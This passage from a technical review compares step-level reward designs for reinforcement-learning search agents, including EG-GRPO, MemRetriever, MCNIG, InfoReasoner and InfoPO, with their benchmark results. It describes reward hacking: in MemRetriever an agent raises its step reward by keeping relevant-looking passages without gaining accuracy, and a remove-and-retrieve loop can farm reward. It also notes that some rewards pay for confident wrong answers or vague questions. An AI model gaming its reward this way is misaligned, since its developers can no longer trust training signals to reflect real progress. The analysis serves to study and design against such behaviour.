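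On 1,200 separate questions, training with coverage credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, with hardly any more searches. But at the same level of coverage, the agent was not consistently better at answering than one trained on outcomes alone. The reward helped the agent find evidence more often, but there was little sign that it helped the agent use that evidence better.

### Facts instead of passages

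*EG-GRPO* replaces annotated passages with a list of facts. For each synthetic question, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, keep the *K* factual claims used to construct it. After the rollout, a language model reads the retrieved text and finds the earliest passage that supports each claim. The reward for turn *t* is

$$r_t=\frac{\text{number of claims first supported at turn }t}{K}$$

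Any page that states the fact can earn the reward, and finding the same fact again earns nothing. However, all claims have equal weight. One example question begins by describing a European tour and asks for the academic journal that published an article. One of its seven claims is that the tour visited Europe, and finding it earns as much as finding the claim that names the journal.

The code sums later rewards with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. It then compares each turn with turns in which the agent had already found exactly the same claims. If there are too few of those, it uses turns with the same number of claims, and if those are also too few, all turns for the question. The standardized result has a weight of 0.5 in the advantage.

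Before training, Luo and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 320 questions. Median coverage was 42% in correct rollouts and 26% in incorrect ones. Easy questions could produce both higher coverage and more correct answers, so this comparison overstates how well coverage separates rollouts on the same question. Training results are better evidence:

| Accuracy (%) | GRPO, 4B | EG-GRPO, 4B | GRPO, 30B | EG-GRPO, 30B |
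|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 6.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 16.7 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 |
| GAIA | 34.8 | 45.9 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| xBench-DS-2505 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 64.2 |
| xBench-DS-2510 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

The average gains over GRPO were 5.0 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. C-GRPO, which adds an evidence-based score to the reward for the whole rollout, gained only 1.3 and 1.8 points. This pattern matches the advantage Huang and colleagues found for crediting individual queries, although the scores use different criteria.

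Matching turns by what the agent already knew contributed less. The smaller model averaged 31.6% when each turn was compared with all others for the same question, against 32.3% with the full method. Using only exact matches lowered the average to 30.1%, presumably because few rollouts find the same facts in the same order.

Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, apply coverage to an agent that searches a store of past conversations and passes a small pool of evidence to another model, which writes the answer. With *G* as the set of annotated gold facts and $E_t$ as the pool after step *t*, a search earns

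$$r_t=\mathrm{Cov}(E_t,G)-\mathrm{Cov}(E_{t-1},G)-\lambda_q C_q$$

where the last term is a small charge for queries. The agent can also remove evidence from the pool, and finding a reward for that step proved harder. An early version scored the remaining evidence by its textual similarity to the gold evidence. The agent learned to keep passages that looked relevant but lacked the key facts, and its step rewards rose while its answers did not improve. This is a direct example of a step reward rising without progress.

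Jiang and colleagues then switched to a coverage check, but found that the agent sometimes removed necessary facts along with redundant ones. The final version subtracts 0.6 for each gold fact lost. If no fact is lost, it adds 0.1 for each item removed, up to 0.3.

That penalty does not equal the coverage lost, so the rewards no longer cancel when the agent drops a fact and retrieves it again. If coverage is the fraction of gold facts in the pool, then on a question with one gold fact the agent gains 1 for finding it, loses 0.6 for removing it, and gains 1 for finding it again. Each cycle of removal and retrieval adds 0.4 minus the query penalty. With two gold facts, each cycle loses 0.1 even before the query penalty. The six-round limit restricts how often the agent can repeat the cycle, and setting the removal penalty to at least the coverage lost would eliminate the gain.

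Reinforcement learning raised answer accuracy on LOCOMO, a test of memory for long conversations, from 78.5% after supervised training to 83.0%. On three sets of 200 questions that require combining several facts, exact match rose by three or four points, only six to eight questions per set. The agent also received a reward for the quality of the final answer, and no experiment removes the coverage reward, so the coverage reward's contribution to these gains is unknown.

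### Right answers against wrong ones

Evidence rewards are impractical when nobody knows which passages or facts a question requires. Comparing answers needs less data. A search that returns a list of rivers makes "Nagold" more probable, but it also makes the other rivers on the list more probable. MCNIG addresses this with a net information gain, which sets the best-supported correct answer against the best-supported wrong one. Using average log-probabilities for the support, with $A^+$ as the correct answers and $A^-$ as the wrong ones, such a reward is the change in

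$$m_t=\max_{a\in A^+}\ell_t(a)-\max_{a\in A^-}\ell_t(a)$$

The process-reward labels that Lee, Hong and Lee compared with sampled continuations use a similar contrast, but subtract the average gain of four wrong answers. The choice between the average and the maximum can matter. These invented probabilities extend the slower river rollout:

| Prefix ends after | Nagold | Neckar | Enz | Danube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
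| Search 1: town | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Search 2: list of rivers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Search 3: page on Calw | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

| Reward | Search 2 | Search 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the right answer alone | 1.90 | 0.75 |
| Minus the average gain of the wrong answers | 0.59 | 1.98 |
| Change in lead over the best wrong answer | −0.12 | 2.55 |

Without a contrast, the list gets more than twice the reward of the page that settles the question. Subtracting the average ranks the page above the list, but the list's reward is still positive because the Danube was never a plausible answer and its unchanged probability lowers the average. With the best wrong answer as the contrast, the list's reward is slightly negative because it helped the Neckar a little more than the Nagold.

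The reward depends on having wrong answers that the model might give. Failed rollouts can supply them, but scoring each one takes another teacher-forced pass. If the set of wrong answers includes "River Nagold" by mistake, real progress makes both it and the right answer, "Nagold", more probable, and the reward disappears. The contrast also doesn't prevent the model from being rewarded for answer reproduction. A lucky guess of "Nagold" makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, so the reward can exceed the plain gain for the right answer alone.

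### Different wordings of one answer

InfoReasoner, introduced in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), handles answers that have several correct wordings. It samples 12 answers with the retrieved evidence in the context and 12 without it. A smaller language model then checks whether each answer logically implies another. Answers that imply each other, such as "Nagold" and "It is the River Nagold", form a group, and the group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities.

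One version of the reward needs no reference answer. It measures how much the evidence reduces the entropy *H* of the distribution over groups:

$$r^{\text{ent}}=H(\text{without evidence})-H(\text{with evidence})$$

This is close to Shannon's meaning of information gain, but it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, the Nagold, a probability of 0.40 and two other rivers 0.30 each. A misleading page then raises the Neckar to 0.95 and lowers the Nagold to 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.20, so the reward for the page is +0.89.

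Hu and colleagues recognize this problem and use another reward in training:

$$r_t=\log p(c^*\mid\text{with evidence})-\log p(c^*\mid\text{without evidence})$$

Here $c^*$ is the group that matches the reference answer, and the misleading page scores −2.08. InfoReasoner therefore needs the reference answer but no labels for its searches. Sampling also reintroduces a weakness of rollout-based rewards, since all 12 answers to a hard question may be wrong, leaving the correct group empty.

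The total reward is 1 for an exact match plus 0.6 times the average gain of the rollout's searches. It applies to the whole rollout, so the search that supplied the gain receives no separate credit. In one case study, two documents together produced more gain than the sum of their separate gains, because neither was enough alone. Comparing each search's evidence with no evidence can therefore undervalue a document that is useful only in combination.

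With 7-billion-parameter models, InfoReasoner reached 41.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 32.4% for Search-R1 trained from a base model and 34.0% for the version trained from an instruction-tuned model. The 9-point gap over the base-model version may not come from InfoReasoner's reward, because ordinary training choices can produce a gap of that size. Jin and colleagues' base model reached 32.6% on HotpotQA with GRPO and outcome rewards alone, and 41.2% when they added a simple format reward. With PPO, it reached 43.3% without the format reward. The evaluations may differ in other ways. AutoRefine, the strongest baseline that Hu and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, scored 41.0%.

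Their ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model is more informative because it varies only the weight of the information gain. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 29.9% at a weight of zero, then 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0% as the weight rose in steps of 0.2. Every positive weight gave higher accuracy than a weight of zero, but the irregular changes between weights suggest that chance moves the results by several points. The average gain across the five positive weights is 2.3 points, about half the 4.7-point gain reported for the best one.

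### Replies that change the next action

For InfoPO's step reward, let *h* be the conversation up to and including the agent's question, *o* the user's reply, and *u* the agent's next action. The question earns

$$r=\ell(u\mid h,o)-\ell(u\mid h,\varnothing)$$

where ∅ replaces the reply with the text "No information found". If a user says that a flight must leave on Friday and the agent then searches for Friday flights, that search would have been unlikely without the reply, and the question that prompted it earns a large reward.

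Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In the proof, the baseline is the agent's average behaviour over all possible replies. The code instead uses its behaviour after the placeholder, which adds a positive amount to the expected reward whenever the two baselines differ. An agent that reads "No information found" will probably ask again, so almost any reply that lets it move on can earn some reward. Repeating specific words from the reply would also raise the reward, even if the agent makes no use of them.

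The results depend heavily on combining this signal with the outcome reward, and on the gate that gives it less weight when outcomes differ:

| Average score | Before training | Step reward only | No gate | Full method | Best other trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.326 | 0.319 | 0.425 | 0.481 | 0.416 |

Without an outcome reward, the smaller model ended slightly below its starting point. Without the gate, the larger model scored below RAGEN, an existing training method.

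On τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks, InfoPO's lead over the best other trained method was at most 1.9 points in any of the three task areas. This lead is small given that the gate should help most where outcomes rarely differ, and 76% to 81% of groups had identical outcomes at the start of training. The evidence is limited because the benchmark has only 178 tasks and both models performed poorly on it, but it is consistent with the small contribution of uniform groups in the coverage experiment.

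A model could exploit the reward by asking vague questions that draw long replies. To test this, Kong and colleagues examined the 10% of turns with the highest step rewards. Targeted questions about missing details made up 58.8% of these turns, and generic open questions made up 12.4%. Response length correlated only weakly with reward (0.157), and targeted questions still received higher rewards when responses were matched for length. Without the gate, however, generic questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer. The step reward alone therefore does not prevent vague questioning, and the outcome reward helps to limit it.

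Scoring the next action with and without each reply also takes more compute than the likelihood rewards for search. Training took about 1.63 times as long on average.

### Scores from a judge

A judge can assess a step without a list of required facts or a suitable answer string. PPR's judge scores steps against principles, which can describe qualities like a clear query or a justified conclusion. Changing the principles changes the reward and requires no new annotations, but the score is only as reliable as the model that applies the principles.

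CW-GRPO gives the judge a narrower role. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a language model assesses how useful each search round was and whether its reasoning was correct. These judgements redistribute the outcome advantage among the rounds of a successful rollout, while failed rollouts keep uniform weights. In schematic form, round *t* of a successful rollout gets

$$\hat A_t=w_t\,A^{\text{out}}$$

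where $w_t$ is the judge's weight. Suppose a successful rollout has an advantage of 1.29 and the judge gives its three searches weights of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.2, which average 1. The searches then get 1.55, 2.06 and 0.26. A confirming search no longer earns as much as the one that found the river.

This limits the damage from a mistaken judge, because the judge cannot make a failed rollout look successful. It also means useful searches in failed rollouts still get the full penalty, and a group with only wrong answers provides no signal, as with InfoMem's success-only reward.

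The best direct evidence on judge errors comes from EG-GRPO. Its judge has the relatively easy task of deciding whether retrieved text supports a stated fact. Human annotators checked the judge's decisions on 67 claims from ten rollouts. It was right about whether the text supported the claim 91.0% of the time, and about which passage first supported it 94.0% of the time. With so few claims, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be as low as 82%. Deciding whether a search was useful requires more interpretation, so a general judge may well make more mistakes.

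A judge's consistent mistakes affect what the model learns because, unlike random ones, they don't average out over many updates. If a judge tends to accept passages that mention the right names without stating the required fact, training will favour searches that return such passages. A human check of rollouts sampled before training may not reveal this, because the policy has not yet learned to make those searches. Repeating the check during training would be a better test.

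In EG-GRPO, the same judging model also grades final answers in both training and evaluation. All the methods trained for that comparison are graded this way, so the setup does not obviously favour EG-GRPO over GRPO, but grading with a second judge would show whether the gains depend on the choice of judge.

The table lists what each reward requires in addition to a reference answer or another way to check the outcome.

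| Reward | Additional requirements | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | None | Useful searches in failed rollouts earn nothing |
| Passage coverage | Subquestions and their supporting passages | A page mentions the answer without supporting it |
| EG-GRPO | Required facts and a judge | A valid page differs from the annotated passage |
| MemRetriever | Gold evidence for each question | The agent repeats searches or keeps irrelevant evidence |
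| MCNIG | Plausible wrong answers | A step makes right and wrong answers more likely together |
| InfoReasoner | Sampled answers and a model that compares their meaning | The reward depends on one wording |
| InfoPO | Replies and the agent's next actions | The task has no single reference answer |
| PPR | Principles and a judge | An answer string does not capture the quality of a step |
| CW-GRPO | A judge for each search round | Every search in a successful rollout gets equal credit |
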